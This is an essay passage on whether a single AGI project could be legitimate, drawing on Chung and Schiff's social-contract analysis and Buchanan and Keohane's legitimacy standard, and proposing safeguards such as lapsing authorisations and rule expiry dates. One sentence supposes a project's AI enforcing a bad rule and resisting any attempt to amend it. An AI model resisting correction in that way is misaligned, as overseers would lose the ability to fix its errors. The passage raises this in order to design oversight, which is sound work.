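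Every ruler so far has needed many people's help, so an AGI project that could govern without it would be different in kind. One remedy would be to make the project's powers lapse unless outsiders renew them. For example, its data centres could need a new authorisation code every six months from most of the participating parliaments, so the project would stop by default if it lost their support. The project could also keep people in the jobs that enforcement depends on, even if machines would do them better.

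A project that only prevented dangerous training would be less open to objections about scope than a state, which taxes people, educates their children, polices their streets and sometimes conscripts them. If the project went on to run the economy, it would control more than any state has, but the difference would still be one of degree.

The project's method of control could differ in kind from a government's, though. As Steingrüber and Baum point out, a self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed makes you go slower without commanding you to. People can break a law and accept the penalty, as Rosa Parks did in 1955 when she refused to give up her seat on a bus. If a project built its rules into every car, phone and bank account, nobody could protest by breaking them. The project could avoid this by working through ordinary laws and courts wherever a breach would not be catastrophic.

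Finally, a project's mistakes might last longer than a state's. The United States repealed its 1920 ban on alcohol in 1933, but the Soviet Union took 69 years to collapse. States also make irreversible mistakes, such as letting people hunt a species to extinction, so for most errors the difference is again one of degree. It becomes one of kind if the mistake removes the means of correcting it, for instance if the project's AI enforces a bad rule and resists any attempt to amend it. The project could give its rules expiry dates, keep older models it could go back to, and delay irreversible steps.

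### AI in government and five social contracts

In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) examine how well governments' current use of AI fits the consent tradition. They compare the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick. For each, they consider three types of consent (explicit, tacit and hypothetical) and three forms of legitimacy. Procedural legitimacy comes from following proper rules, moral-substantive legitimacy from meeting standards such as justice, and recognitional legitimacy from people accepting the authority as rightful. Chung and Schiff interpret texts and current practice, and they don't measure public opinion.

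Chung and Schiff find that AI in government falls short under all five theories, though for different reasons. Governments rarely ask for explicit consent to it. Tacit consent fails because people can't realistically opt out of automated tax filing or welfare decisions. Hypothetical consent fails in some cases. For example, people behind a veil of ignorance could not rationally endorse a system that allocated health care using biased data if they understood the bias. The theories also have gaps, because none of the five philosophers anticipated authority that private companies help to exercise across borders through systems few people understand.

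Chung and Schiff therefore take a principle from each philosopher. They don't discuss a single AGI project, but the last column of the table lists what each principle might require of one.

| Philosopher | Principle for AI in government | What it might require of a single project |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | The law names an authority that answers for each system | An outside court can hear claims against the board |
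| Locke | Officials can reverse decisions that affect people's rights | The board can restore access that it wrongly cut off |
| Rousseau | Citizens help to write the rules | Assemblies from many countries help to write the AI's constitution |
| Rawls | Auditors check for unfair effects, and officials correct them | Outsiders check who receives the benefits |
| Nozick | People keep practical alternatives | People can live and work without the project's AI |

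The combination is useful as a list of safeguards, but the five philosophers would not all accept it as a contract. Nozick, for example, thought taxing people to redistribute wealth was on a par with forced labour, so he would reject much of what Rawls wanted.

Chung and Schiff also propose tracking whether affected communities believe the use of AI is fair and accountable. A health service could use regular surveys to find out where its system was failing people. They would be much less useful for judging a project that could persuade people to give the answers it wanted.

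The main difference is that they test AI that helps a government decide who gets welfare or whom the police should watch, which they treat as a means for people to exercise power. If a welfare system wrongly cuts off a woman's payments, a court can order the government to restore them, and voters can punish the minister. An AGI project might itself be the government, with no independent court above it. Nozick's principle would be especially hard for a single project to meet, because it would be the only maker of the most capable AI.

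### What Buchanan and Keohane would ask of a project

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They think neither state consent nor national-style democracy is an adequate standard, and they look for one less demanding than full justice. People who disagree about justice can then still agree on which institutions deserve support.

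In their sense, a legitimate institution is morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance. The people subject to the rules have reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they like a particular rule. These reasons need not amount to a duty to obey, so an AGI project would have to prove less than under Simmons's definition.

The standard has three substantive conditions:

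1. *Minimal moral acceptability.* The institution doesn't persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence.
2. *Comparative benefit.* It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible and acceptable alternative would provide much greater ones without excessive costs of change.
3. *Institutional integrity.* Its conduct doesn't depart grossly from its own procedures and goals.

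The United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme illustrates the third condition. It let Iraq, while under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food, but more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. Buchanan and Keohane don't treat any of the three conditions as strictly necessary. In their view, an institution's claim grows stronger as it meets more of them and meets them more fully, and failing to meet one may be excusable if the alternatives are grim.

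An AGI project could promise to respect basic rights, and outsiders could check whether it did. To show comparative benefit, it would have to do better than an inspection treaty or several projects under common limits, not just better than an unregulated race. Under the clause about the costs of change, the project might pass the test just by being hard to remove, since replacing its AI could cost too much once hospitals and power grids ran on it. It would be fairer to make the comparison before the project starts and to require the project to keep alternatives available. A project's integrity is impossible to judge before it has a record, which is a good reason to give it small powers first.

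Outsiders can't apply these conditions without information, so Buchanan and Keohane add requirements about accountability and openness. Accountability requires standards, information about whether the institution meets them, and someone who can penalize it if it doesn't. The institution must also be accountable to the right people. The World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. An AGI project that answered only to the United States would have the same defect.

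Outsiders must also be able to challenge the standards themselves. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to justify their important policies in public and to give critics time to respond. If an institution keeps refusing to release information critics need, people should presume it is illegitimate. This rule is practical because outsiders can see a refusal more easily than they can find out what the institution is withholding.

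A project would have good reasons to keep its model weights secret, but it could still publish its AI's constitution, its safety tests and its reasons for each large training run, and give independent inspectors access to the rest. Publishing the AI's reasoning would not be enough, though, if the inspectors could not understand it.

Even this standard relies partly on consent, since Buchanan and Keohane still want rights-respecting democracies to keep consenting. But they treat this as a strong presumption, and not every such state has to agree. For example, a democracy fighting an unjust war could not discredit an institution set up to restrain such wars just by opposing it.

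They also designed the standard for institutions that don't try to monopolize force and that need states' consent for their major actions. A project that inspected data centres would fit this description, but one that had become a world government would be closer to a new state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Buchanan's separate test for new states. A new state must protect basic human rights, including a minimal form of democracy, and treat outsiders justly. It must also not have come about by usurpation, so a project that seized power from legitimate governments would fail however well it ruled afterwards.
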